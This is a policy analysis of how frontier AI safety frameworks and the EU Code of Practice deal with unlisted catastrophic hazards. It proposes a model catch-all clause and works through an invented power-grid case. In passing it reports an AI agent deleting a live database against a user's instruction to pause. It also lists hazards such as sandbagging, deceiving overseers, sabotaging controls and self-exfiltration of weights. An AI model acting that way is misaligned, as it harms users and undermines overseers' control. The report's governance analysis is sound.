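# Allowing for unlisted and emerging hazards in AI risk thresholds

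## What a list of named hazards covers and what it leaves out

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models publish policies for managing catastrophic risk from those models. Anthropic and OpenAI issued the first in late 2023, and at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to adopt one. METR, the research organisation that first proposed these policies, counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025 in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

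Such a policy is usually called a frontier AI framework, or framework for short. Its core is a list of risk domains, such as cyberattack, each of which is a named group of hazards. A hazard is any source of possible harm, whether a capability, a behaviour or a way of using a model. Most companies set one or more thresholds for each domain. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards before the company releases it or, in some cases, continues training it.

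The list is short, and a catastrophe could come from something that is not on it. An unlisted hazard is one for which a given framework sets no threshold, whether its writers left it out on purpose or never thought of it. Anyone who wants to limit catastrophic risk as a whole has to allow for such hazards. They can write a clause that covers any hazard that could lead to a specified outcome, reserve part of their risk tolerance for unlisted hazards, choose safeguards that work whatever the hazard is, or search for new hazards on a schedule. All of these approaches depend on knowing what the list covers and why it leaves other hazards out.

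### Limits on ability and limits on risk

Most thresholds in current frameworks are capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the framework requires further safeguards. The version of Anthropic's framework that METR surveyed had one at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Testers can check for this by giving the model relevant tasks and comparing the results with what people achieve without it.

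A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Older industries have many. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sketches a possible threshold for AI, under which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

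A risk threshold can be used to set a capability threshold. In the procedure that Koessler and colleagues recommend, a company or regulator first decides how much risk is too much. Analysts then build risk models, which trace the pathways from an AI model's abilities to harm, and use them to look for the level of ability at which risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. Day-to-day decisions are based mainly on this threshold because direct estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for that purpose.

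A complete risk model would contain every pathway to harm, and nobody knows how to build one for a general-purpose technology. Koessler and colleagues therefore accept that analysts may begin with a few key scenarios, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the same advice. The advice is sensible, but it leaves any scenario that nobody has modelled without a capability threshold.

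Even for listed hazards, thresholds are only loosely tied to risk. Companies have mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that is, which can make a threshold stricter than it needs to be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that capability thresholds often neglect outside factors such as who the attackers are. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 2026) has tiers called "risk thresholds", but a model's tier depends on whether it could substantially contribute to a described scenario, not on how likely that scenario is.

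### Why the lists look alike

Of the twelve frameworks in METR's table of covered threats, eleven list chemical, biological or similar weapons, and eleven list cyberattack or malicious code. Eight list automated AI research, loss of control or something closely related. Meta was not among the eight, but it added loss of control in 2026. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation, and only NVIDIA and Cohere list unlawful discrimination. Whether a hazard is unlisted therefore depends on the framework. For example, Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI does not.

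Lists also gain and lose entries over time. When Koessler and colleagues described the three frameworks that existed in mid-2024, they mentioned persuasion as one of the main domains.

The frameworks resemble each other partly because later companies drew on the 2023 documents, and partly because of the methods developers used. Developers borrowed threat modelling, the practice of working out how an adversary could reach a harmful result, from cybersecurity and national security, where weapons and intrusions are the standard cases. They could also reason from the history of weapons and cyberattacks, which governments broadly agree are dangerous. Autonomous behaviour has no such history, which may be why the frameworks describe it in so many different ways.

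The tests for inclusion explain the rest. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives four features of the risks for which a framework is especially valuable. Meta has four criteria of its own and seeks risks for its framework that satisfy all of them.

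| Test | Frontier Model Forum | Meta | What tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added risk | The model raises risk beyond what similarly effective existing tools allow | "Net new": at that scale, at that cost or for that actor, the outcome is out of reach without general-purpose AI | Harm that older tools make just as easy |
| Size | Severe harm to many people, or damage in the tens of billions of dollars | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects | Harm that is common but small in each case |
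| Pathway | A credible route to extreme harm, even an unlikely one | A causal pathway with at least one scenario that testers can simulate | Harm with no known route or, at Meta, no workable simulation |
| Speed or permanence | Effects that could be instantaneous or irreversible, typically with little warning | Effects that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Slow harm that people can still partly repair |

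Each test has a reasonable purpose, and each has a cost that a drafter should know about.

Under the test of added risk, a model isn't counted as dangerous for providing help that a search engine already provides. But if a company compares its new model with everything already available, including other companies' models, a series of models can each add little enough risk to pass the test and together add a lot. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Meta's current wording avoids some of it by using a world without general-purpose AI as the baseline. In 2025 the Forum described Meta's baseline as including other frontier models.

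Size is probably the least stable of the tests in use, though it sounds like the simplest. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses a model that pursues a wrongly specified goal, which safety engineers already recognise as a hazard. Under a size test, a framework could count this as a hazard only when the damage reaches billions of dollars. Yet the defect is the same in a minor office tool and in a system that runs a port. Only the deployment differs, and a company may not know the deployment when it writes its list.

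Meta's pathway test is stricter than the Forum's. Both require a credible route, but Meta also requires a scenario that testers can stage, so that its staff can implement the framework based on evidence. But whether a hazard can be staged has little to do with how much harm it could do, so a list built this way leans towards hazards that are convenient to test.

Both versions of the test of speed or permanence join the two conditions with "or", so a gradual harm that nobody can undo should still pass. The test excludes only harms that are gradual and at least partly repairable. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sorts AI risks into five broad areas, including one for imbalances that build up through long and widespread use, with employment and education as its examples. Meta acknowledges that harms of this sort may be catastrophic but assigns them to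 other safety processes in the company.

### Four kinds of unlisted hazard

Sorting unlisted hazards by what is missing is more useful than treating them as one group, because what is missing determines what anyone can do about them. Policy writers tend to group them together as "unknown risks."

Some hazards are known and excluded on purpose. For example, people can name and track long-run damage to education, but it fails the test of speed or permanence. To make sure someone is responsible for such a hazard, the company records why it left the hazard out, says which other process or public body deals with it, checks that the process exists, and reopens the decision when the facts change. Horizon scanning, an organised search for new hazards, would not help because these hazards are already known.

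Other hazards are known but nobody can measure them yet. One example is a model that directs a swarm of commercial drones against people or infrastructure, which Meta keeps on a watch list of hazards that it studies without binding thresholds. The remedy is to fund the development of a measure and decide what precautions apply until it is ready. That work needs a deadline, because hazards can otherwise stay on a watch list indefinitely.

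A hazard can also arise from a combination of listed domains, or by an unexpected route within one. For example, a model might be moderately capable at both hacking and biology but stay below the threshold for each. Someone could use it to break into a firm that screens orders for genetic material, then to plan an order that the screening would have stopped. In Meta's framework, a model reaches the "high" tier if it could substantially contribute to any one threat scenario, so partial contributions to two scenarios may trigger nothing unless someone has listed the combined scenario.

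Harm by an unexpected route has already happened on a small scale. The World Internet Conference recounts that in July 2025 an AI agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes. Nobody died, and the platform responded by separating its development and production databases. A test of offensive hacking skill would not have revealed this risk, because the agent already had access to the database.

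Adding another domain to the list does little for hazards like these, since the relevant domains are often there already. The remedy is to test whole systems with the tools and permissions they will have in use, and to write scenarios that cross domains. However, Ziosi and colleagues count complex interactions among the field's open problems, because the established techniques for finding hazards were developed for bounded systems with predictable behaviour. They also find that many companies attend mostly to what a model can do and less to its access and surroundings, which were the source of the deleted database.

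Last, there are hazards that nobody foresees. Examples can only be given in hindsight, and the best-known is chlorofluorocarbons. Engineers adopted these gases as refrigerants around 1930 because they were neither poisonous nor flammable, the two main dangers of earlier refrigerants. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. Stricter tests for toxicity or flammability would not have revealed this. Meta acknowledges in a footnote that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario and that "unknown unknowns" always remain possible.

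No one can assign an owner, build an instrument or write a scenario for a hazard that no one has thought of. The remaining options are to leave room in the total for such hazards, prefer safeguards that work without identifying the hazard, and keep looking for new ones. These measures are imprecise and expensive, which is a good reason not to use them for hazards that someone could simply list.

Hazards move between these groups, and the boundaries also depend on how finely a company divides its domains. Meta lists chemical and biological weapons but keeps nuclear and radiological ones on its watch list, reasoning that access to materials limits nuclear attackers more than access to expert information does. Other companies group all four under CBRN.

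### Residual risk, safety margin and reserve

People mix up three quantities when they discuss unlisted hazards, and this usually makes a framework look safer than it is. An invented example shows how the quantities differ.

Suppose a regulator will accept a probability of 10 in 10,000 per year that a company's models cause a catastrophe, from all sources together. This is the total risk budget. The regulator allots 2 in 10,000 to each of three listed domains. The remaining 4 in 10,000 is the reserve for unlisted hazards.

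The limit for cyberattack is 2 in 10,000. The company's analysts think their estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, so the company goes ahead only if the estimate is 1 in 10,000 or less. The gap of 1 in 10,000 is a safety margin, which is extra room below a threshold to cover error in assessing a listed hazard.

Residual risk is the risk that remains from both listed and unlisted hazards after the company has applied its safeguards. It is a fact about the models and their use, whereas the budget, the reserve and the margin are decisions.

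A conservative threshold for cyberattack provides a margin for errors in measuring that risk. The most common mistake is to treat this margin as the reserve, by claiming that conservative thresholds also cover hazards the company has missed. Halving the permitted estimate for cyberattack does not itself address a drone swarm or an unforeseen chemical effect, and if the company counts the margin towards those, it no longer has a margin for its cyber estimates. A stricter threshold may bring in a broad safeguard earlier, such as tighter control over who can copy the model, and that safeguard may reduce other risks as well, but the company would have to show the safeguard's benefit separately.

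The other mistake is to treat the residual risk in a company's assessment as all the risk that remains. Meta defines residual risk broadly, as the level of risk a model presents after mitigations, but its staff usually assess how far the mitigated model would contribute to a threat scenario. The result can therefore only reflect scenarios that somebody has described. Feakins and colleagues explain that in safety engineering a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. A risk owner cannot knowingly accept a risk that the assessment leaves out. European law makes a related distinction for high-risk AI systems by requiring that both the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk be acceptable.

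### Why meeting every threshold does not settle the total

Write $R_1, \dots, R_n$ for the probabilities of catastrophe from each of $n$ listed domains over a year, and $R_U$ for the probability from everything unlisted, combinations included. The total then obeys

$$R_U \;\le\; R_{\text{total}} \;\le\; R_1 + \dots + R_n + R_U .$$

At best, thresholds limit $R_1$ to $R_n$. They do not limit $R_U$, and the total can never be smaller than $R_U$. In the invented example, all three listed domains could be well within their limits while unlisted hazards had a probability of 1 in 100. The total would then be at least ten times the budget, and no test would have detected the excess. Capability thresholds are weaker still, because they do not specify probabilities even for the listed domains.

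Risk analysts call the doubt about $R_U$ completeness uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about whether an analysis has included everything that matters. Measuring the listed hazards better does not reduce it. A longer list may reduce it somewhat, but a list can also make it harder to notice. Ziosi and colleagues, citing earlier work by Koessler and Schuett, warn that risk catalogues may give a misleading sense of completeness when little data supports them.

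One fair argument for a short list is that a framework covering every speculative hazard would be impossible to apply, and the Frontier Model Forum warns developers against becoming overly speculative. Another is that weapons, cyberattack and loss of control may well account for most of the catastrophic risk from AI. The tests for inclusion do not establish this, because they examine hazards one at a time and nobody applies them to the unlisted hazards as a group. Anyone who relies on the claim that $R_U$ is small needs separate evidence for it.

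The question also becomes more pressing as safeguards improve. Suppose the listed hazards carry a risk of 6 in 10,000 and the unlisted ones 4 in 10,000, and the company then cuts the listed risk tenfold. Total risk falls from 10 to 4.6 in 10,000. Unlisted hazards now make up almost nine-tenths of the remaining risk, and even perfect safeguards in every listed domain could remove only another 0.6 in 10,000.

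## Writing a catch-all category into a developer's framework

A developer can use a catch-all category to cover hazards its framework doesn't list. Such a clause applies to a hazard because of its possible outcome, or because nobody can tell how bad it would be. Whoever drafts the clause has to settle what triggers it, who has to prove what, what the company must then do, and who decides. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published relevant text, but none of their current versions settles all four questions for unlisted hazards.

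### What triggers the clause

The simplest trigger for a catch-all category is a level of harm. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI uses this definition to decide which capabilities to list, but a drafter could make it the trigger itself, requiring safeguards for any model that could plausibly cause harm on that scale by any route. "Plausibly" is hard to apply consistently, because an imaginative employee can connect almost any capable model to thousands of deaths, and a sceptical manager can dismiss every such story as speculation.

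Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July, already contains an outcome standard. The last of its four thresholds covers AI systems that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. Above that threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer argue that no user, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The argument has to cover catastrophic harm by any means. But Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry and declines to commit to it alone. The standard also applies only once a model can transform research, an ability Anthropic currently tests for only in AI research, and an unlisted hazard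 could appear well before then.

Another possible trigger is a general rise in capability. Version 2.2 of the same policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), used one to decide when a model needed comprehensive testing. The trigger was either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements from further training and similar methods. People can check a trigger like this, and it works even for hazards that no one foresees. However, it doesn't measure danger, and every major new model will meet it. Because a company would soon rewrite a clause that made it stop work at every fourfold increase, the trigger can carry only a light consequence, such as a slower release.

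A clause can also apply when the company cannot tell how large a risk is. Meta's critical tier, the highest of three, includes some "novel catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity we cannot adequately characterize or bound". A model is critical if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned deployment, "including through" the introduction of such novel risks. The phrase falls short of a complete catch-all because the condition it expands on already requires a threat scenario. Meta writes those scenarios itself, through threat modelling, and cannot have written one for a hazard that nobody has thought of.

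The rest of the document supports the narrow reading. Meta states the critical threshold in two other places, and both times it mentions the threat scenario but not the novel risks. Meta can add new scenarios, but a new outcome has to meet its inclusion criteria, which require a scenario that testers can simulate. A risk that no current method can characterise seems unlikely to qualify.

So the clause probably does not stand alone, though it may still matter within a listed domain. Suppose a model could help experts design a pathogen unlike any existing one, and Meta's biologists could not estimate how far it would spread. Novel biological weapons are on Meta's list, so the uncertainty could count towards the critical tier. Meta's staff could also choose to read the clause more broadly, since it adds little otherwise. A drafter who wants the broader reading should replace "including through"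 with "or if it introduces", and state that no threat scenario is needed.

A framework that uses inability as a trigger should also tie it to something observable. In August 2026 Anthropic assessed an unreleased system it calls Model 2. It was less confident than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered capability gains, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A clause could name that condition, because a company whose main tests no longer separate a new model from its predecessor has lost one of its means of bounding the risk. Another possible sign is a departure from predicted performance. Meta already predicts how each model will perform from a group of comparable models and tracks performance against that prediction during development.

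### Who has to prove what

Most frameworks treat an unlisted hazard as harmless until somebody shows otherwise. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind explicitly deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the listed capability levels, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe risk scenarios. That inference is reasonable for scenarios the company has analysed, but for any others it assumes, without evidence, that the model lacks the necessary abilities. Meta is a little more careful. For the scenarios it has outlined, it considers a model in its lowest tier safe to deploy broadly without specific mitigations, and it allows other factors into the final decision.

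Under version 2.2 of its framework, since replaced, Anthropic's comprehensive testing had to include a compelling case that it was not leaving out any threat model that carried substantial risk. A threat model here is a combination of actor, route and type of harm. If Anthropic could not make the required case, it would treat the AI model as having passed the capability threshold. It would then apply its stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, and test whether the AI model needed even stronger ones. Together with the effective-compute trigger, this requirement came closer to a working catch-all than anything in the four current texts.

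The catch-all had two weaknesses. First, the duty appeared under the words "for each capability threshold", so a reader could take it to cover only neglected routes to listed hazards, such as an overlooked way of making a biological weapon. Second, it triggered the same safeguards as the listed hazards. ASL-3 protected against misuse and theft of the weights, so it might do nothing about an unlisted hazard that involved neither. ASL-3 is also no longer an extra precaution once a company applies it anyway, and Anthropic now promises to maintain ASL-3 protections or better against chemical and biological misuse.

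Anthropic dropped the duty when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It rewrote the policy mainly because total risk depends on several developers, so it no longer wanted to promise absolute safety on its own. Version 3.4 requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must give Anthropic's criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, cover "at a minimum" the threat models in the policy's table, and include any other considerations material to the analysis. It must also assess overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic can therefore discuss a threat outside the table, but the policy doesn't require it to look for one, argue that none exists, or respond in any particular way if it finds one.

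The reports so far have mostly covered the risks in the table. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covered a small number of catastrophic risks that the company considered especially salient. The second, from August 2026, is 186 pages long. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it assesses misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, which are not all the catastrophic risks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found it odd that cyberattack was not among the core threat models. He understood the argument that cyberattack is not catastrophic enough by itself, but thought Anthropic had to deal with it in practice.

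The change had some advantages, because outsiders can dispute a public statement of overall risk, and the old duty may have required proof that nobody could honestly provide. But readers of a Risk Report can no longer hold Anthropic to the claim that it has missed nothing important.

OpenAI gave a real example of a reversed burden of proof in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that after tests and expert assessments of Astra, a model still in preparation, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had not established that the model was dangerous, but Axios reported that it was slowing the release because it could not rule out these capabilities.

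This was possible because OpenAI had written down what "critical" meant. One version of its cyber threshold is a model that, with suitable tools, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. Evaluators can try to rule out something that specific, but not "anything else", so a catch-all needs someone to first describe a hazard in enough detail for others to examine. The company then has to show that the risk is small. The person who raises the hazard should not have to prove that harm is likely, because the company has both the evidence and the model.

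Meta gives a provisional "high" rating to a model that succeeds on enough of its simpler hacking challenges, and will not deploy the model in the proposed form until harder tests are complete. The same approach would suit a credible unlisted hazard, because a company would then gain nothing by delaying the assessment.

### What the company must do before a threshold exists

Applying Meta's clause to a model would in effect halt its development until risk assessment methods improve. Meta will continue developing a critical model only when its risk assessments are complete and its safeguards have reduced the risk to the lowest tier, and nobody can complete the assessment for a risk that current methods cannot bound. A halt may be the right response to a real emergency, but the prospect of one also gives everyone involved a reason to avoid deciding that the clause applies.

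Watch lists are at the other extreme, and mostly commit a company to studying the hazards on them. Meta's watch list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as physical autonomy, meaning AI that operates machines or infrastructure. As a first test of physical autonomy, Meta suggests having a model try to fly a drone in a simple simulation from down the street to a particular piece of furniture in a house. A model that fails would probably be unable to do anything more dangerous in the real world. The list also includes further loss-of-control scenarios. In one, people come to depend on AI to check AI decisions and gradually lose the ability to check or override those decisions themselves. In another, a model copies its own weights out of the company or acquires money and computing power for itself.

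These entries are specific enough to guide research, but Meta sets no deadline for setting a threshold for each entry or removing it from the list. It also sets no interim safeguard for a model that turns out to have one of the abilities. For physical autonomy, it mentions monitoring for attempts to control weapons or infrastructure, but only as a "potential pathway".

OpenAI has gone further in this respect. Its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of 2023, had a broader workstream for identifying unknown categories of catastrophic risk. The 2025 version introduced five research categories, which are capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria for full tracking, and gives a potential response for each.

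| Research category | What it means | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction | A report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is also highly capable in a tracked category |
| Sandbagging | Performing differently in tests than in real use | Better testing methods, or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability |
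| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself and gaining resources, with severe harm as the result | Promotion to a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving overseers or sabotaging controls | Safeguards that hold up against the behaviour, if the model is also highly capable in a tracked category |
| Nuclear and radiological | Helping someone create such a threat | Stronger safeguards, in consultation with the US government |

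A response written in advance is better than a promise to study a hazard. The upper estimate for sandbagging is a particularly good model because it gives staff a working assumption while they remain uncertain. But each response is only "potential", and all five categories cover named hazards, whereas the 2023 workstream was aimed at hazards that did not yet have names. OpenAI still looks for new hazards through its general process for deciding which capabilities to track or study, but that search is now less prominent in the framework.

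The research categories also include hazards that were once tracked. OpenAI used to track model autonomy, but in 2025 it kept only the self-improvement part as a tracked category and moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to research. Persuasion was also a tracked category in 2023, and its critical level was content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In 2025 OpenAI concluded that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and dropped the category without moving it to research. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that much of the answer to persuasion has to come from society as a whole, but he did not think this excused OpenAI. A framework therefore needs a rule for removing hazards as well as adding them. A hazard that loses its threshold could go on the watch list for a fixed period, with a named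 person responsible for saying when it should return.

OpenAI does not seem to have replaced the 2025 text. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws, and OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI was still using the framework, applying it to Astra in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

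Anthropic's 2025 policy had a watch list with one entry, the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated cyberattacks. Anthropic promised to consult experts, run tests before or after release, and work out in a future version what threshold and safeguards were appropriate. It left out persuasion, explaining in a footnote that this was not yet well enough understood. The table in version 3.4 includes neither cyberattacks nor persuasion. An entry can therefore drop off a watch list without ever getting a threshold, which is worrying unless the company explains why.

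Google DeepMind has no watch list, but it promises to keep assessing whether severe risks may arise in other domains and to update its approach "as appropriate". The promise has some substance, because the list has changed since Google DeepMind (2024), which covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The 2026 version also covers harmful manipulation and chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. It introduced tracked capability levels too, with proportionate mitigations for significant risks that appear below its main thresholds. Google DeepMind has set these levels only in domains that were already listed, but it may add others. Tracked levels would suit a newly recognised hazard that deserves some precautions before anyone can justify the full set.

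### Who decides

A catch-all category requires far more judgement than a capability threshold, which someone can apply mostly by reading test results. Who applies the catch-all can therefore matter more than how it is worded.

All four companies make the decision internally. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the tier, and the officer supervises the director. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can request an outside review. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that Google DeepMind's section on governance is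 thin and that its framework still relies on internal judgement.

| Developer | Nearest thing to a catch-all | What follows for an unlisted hazard | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | "Cannot bound" wording, probably tied to a threat scenario; a watch list | Study, unless Meta reads its wording generously | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
| OpenAI | Research categories | Study, with a potential response for each named category | Senior management |
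| Anthropic | Room for other threats in Risk Reports | Disclosure if Anthropic considers the threat material | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | Promise to assess other domains | An update "as appropriate" | Internal governance bodies |

Executives are well placed to make the final decision because they have access to confidential evidence, can act quickly, and are accountable for the consequences. But they also bear the cost of a delayed release, and an unlisted hazard rarely comes with a test result that would compel them to act. A clause can reduce this conflict of interest by separating three powers: raising a hazard, judging the company's answer, and lifting a restriction. Many people should be able to raise a hazard, but only people with no part in the release should hold the other two powers. Meta is developing procedures for employees to report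 any specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from catastrophic risk, and similar procedures could be used to raise unlisted hazards.

### Two ways for a clause to fail

A catch-all clause can be so vague that nobody ever applies it. Words such as "adequately" and "as appropriate" are hard to avoid, but if no one is required to decide whether the clause's condition is met, it is easiest never to consider it. Outsiders then cannot tell whether no model has met the condition or no one has checked. Developers can fix this by recording a short decision on whether the clause applies to each major model, even when it does not.

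The opposite failure is a clause so broad that every model falls under it. Anthropic's old duty came close to this. On a strict reading, every capable model would have failed, because nobody can prove that a company has found every dangerous use of a general-purpose system. A company in that position can stop releasing models or accept a weaker standard of proof. Commercial pressure favours the weaker standard, which can make an overly broad clause too vague in practice.

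A broad category causes fewer problems when the developer can readily do what it requires. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, and its assessments had become more subjective than it liked. It had already responded by promising a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 2026). It could write these reports without deciding whether each model had reached the threshold.

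A drafter can check whether a catch-all clause applies too often or too rarely by testing it on the company's last ten models. If it covers all ten, the clause needs a narrower trigger or a lighter consequence. If it covers none, someone should be able to describe a realistic model that it would cover. The test cannot establish that the clause would pick out the right models, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from unlisted hazards to compare the results with.

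### A model clause and an invented case

The following clause puts these choices together. Its numbers are placeholders.

> This clause applies when someone describes in writing how a model could contribute to 1,000 or more deaths or comparable damage, no threshold in this framework covers that route, and the route depends on an ability, tool or form of access that the company's models lacked on [fixed date]. Any employee, outside tester or director may invoke the clause, and the person who raised the hazard need not show that harm is likely. The team responsible for the model then has 60 days to show that the ability, tool or access adds little to the risk. Until the review board accepts that showing, the company may not give the ability, tool or access to more users. If the board has not accepted it after 60 days, the company withdraws the ability, tool or access. The review board consists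 of people with no role in the release. It publishes a summary of each decision, and its acceptance lapses after a year. If the company's main tests no longer distinguish a new model from its predecessor, the company releases the model in stages and looks for new hazards before each stage, even if nobody has described one.

The fixed date in paragraph 1 guards against risk creep. Paragraph 4 includes the yearly lapse because a showing can turn out to be wrong. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after it discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content.

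Suppose a company has built a model that can run refrigeration plants, water pumps and other heavy electrical equipment. Customers are trying it at 500 sites, and the company plans to expand to 20,000. An engineer notices that copies of the model respond to changes in the electricity price within the same few seconds. If each site uses 150 kilowatts, 20,000 sites switching off or on together could change electricity demand by 3,000 megawatts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. Such a sudden change might bring down a regional grid, and a blackout lasting several days in winter could kill more than 1,000 people.

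None of the usual domains covers this case, because there is no attacker and every copy is doing what its owner asked. Meta's watch list comes close, but its entry on AI that operates infrastructure is about malicious behaviour by the model and attacks by outsiders.

The engineer writes a page on the route. The model's control of equipment is new since the fixed date, so paragraph 1 is satisfied, and the company may not expand beyond the 500 trial sites, which together can move only 75 megawatts. Customers can still use the model for everything else. The team adds a random delay of up to 15 minutes at each site, which spreads the 3,000 megawatts to an average of about 3.3 megawatts per second. It then simulates all 20,000 sites and asks a grid operator to check the result. The review board accepts the showing on condition that the delay runs in the equipment's own controller, where the model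 cannot skip it.

In the same month, another employee writes that the model "could help a dictator stay in power". That may be true and important, but the employee doesn't explain how the model would help or identify any new capability. The board records in two lines that the clause does not apply and passes the note to whoever keeps the watch list.

The clause worked in the first case because an engineer happened to compare the timing of different copies. If nobody had, paragraphs 1 to 4 would have had no effect. Paragraph 5 might have held the release at a few hundred sites for a while, but only if the company's tests had stopped registering gains. A 75-megawatt swing would have revealed the problem only to someone looking at the electricity data.

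## Checking what the law requires for unlisted hazards

A company can drop a catch-all clause from its own framework at any time, so it matters whether the law requires one. That depends mostly on how a statute defines the risk that developers must manage. An open definition describes the kinds of effect that count, such as serious harm to public health, and leaves developers to identify and manage the hazards that could cause them, including hazards nobody has named. A closed definition lists the hazards, and developers have no duty to manage any others until lawmakers extend the list.

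The European Union's definition names four risks but also covers risks it doesn't list. California, New York and Illinois use almost identical wording to limit their definitions to the risks listed.

### The EU's definition of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". Article 3(65) sets three conditions for such a risk. It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the models.

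These conditions don't restrict the type of harm or set a minimum death toll or cost in euros. They exclude harms that a much weaker model could cause just as easily. They may also exclude harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, at least until those harms begin and become "actual".

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out how a company can meet its duties under the Act. The European Commission published the final text in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

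### What the Code requires beyond the four named risks

Measure 2.1 of the Code requires every signatory to identify "the specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4", which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. It also requires a wider search, which begins with "compiling a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic".

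The company bases this list on the five types of harm in the Act. Appendix 1.1 adds about a dozen examples that the company must draw on, including major accidents and risks to public mental health, the environment and economic security. The company must also consider incidents, near misses, what it learns from monitoring released models, and relevant information from the Commission's AI Office or its scientific advisers. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic.

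Under Appendix 1.2, the Act's three conditions are essential, but "high velocity" and difficulty of reversal are only contributing characteristics. A harm that is too slow or too reversible to count under a company's framework can therefore still be a systemic risk in the EU. Appendix 1.3 also describes its long list of possible sources of risk as "non-exhaustive".

The wording of Measure 2.1 suggests that a signatory cannot assess only the four specified risks, because the wider search would then add nothing to the measure. Under the EU law principle of *effet utile*, a provision should have some practical effect. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies this principle to the Code's rules on who manages risk inside a company, and the principle fits Measure 2.1 equally well. Measure 7.3 also requires the signatory to describe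 its search in a report to the AI Office, so a signatory that finds no fifth risk must explain how it looked, though it need not prove that no such risk exists.

Once a company identifies a further risk, it writes scenarios, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and monitors the model after release. The tests must include open-ended ones "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Their stated purpose under Measure 3.2 is to understand a risk already on the company's list, though they might also expose an unlisted hazard.

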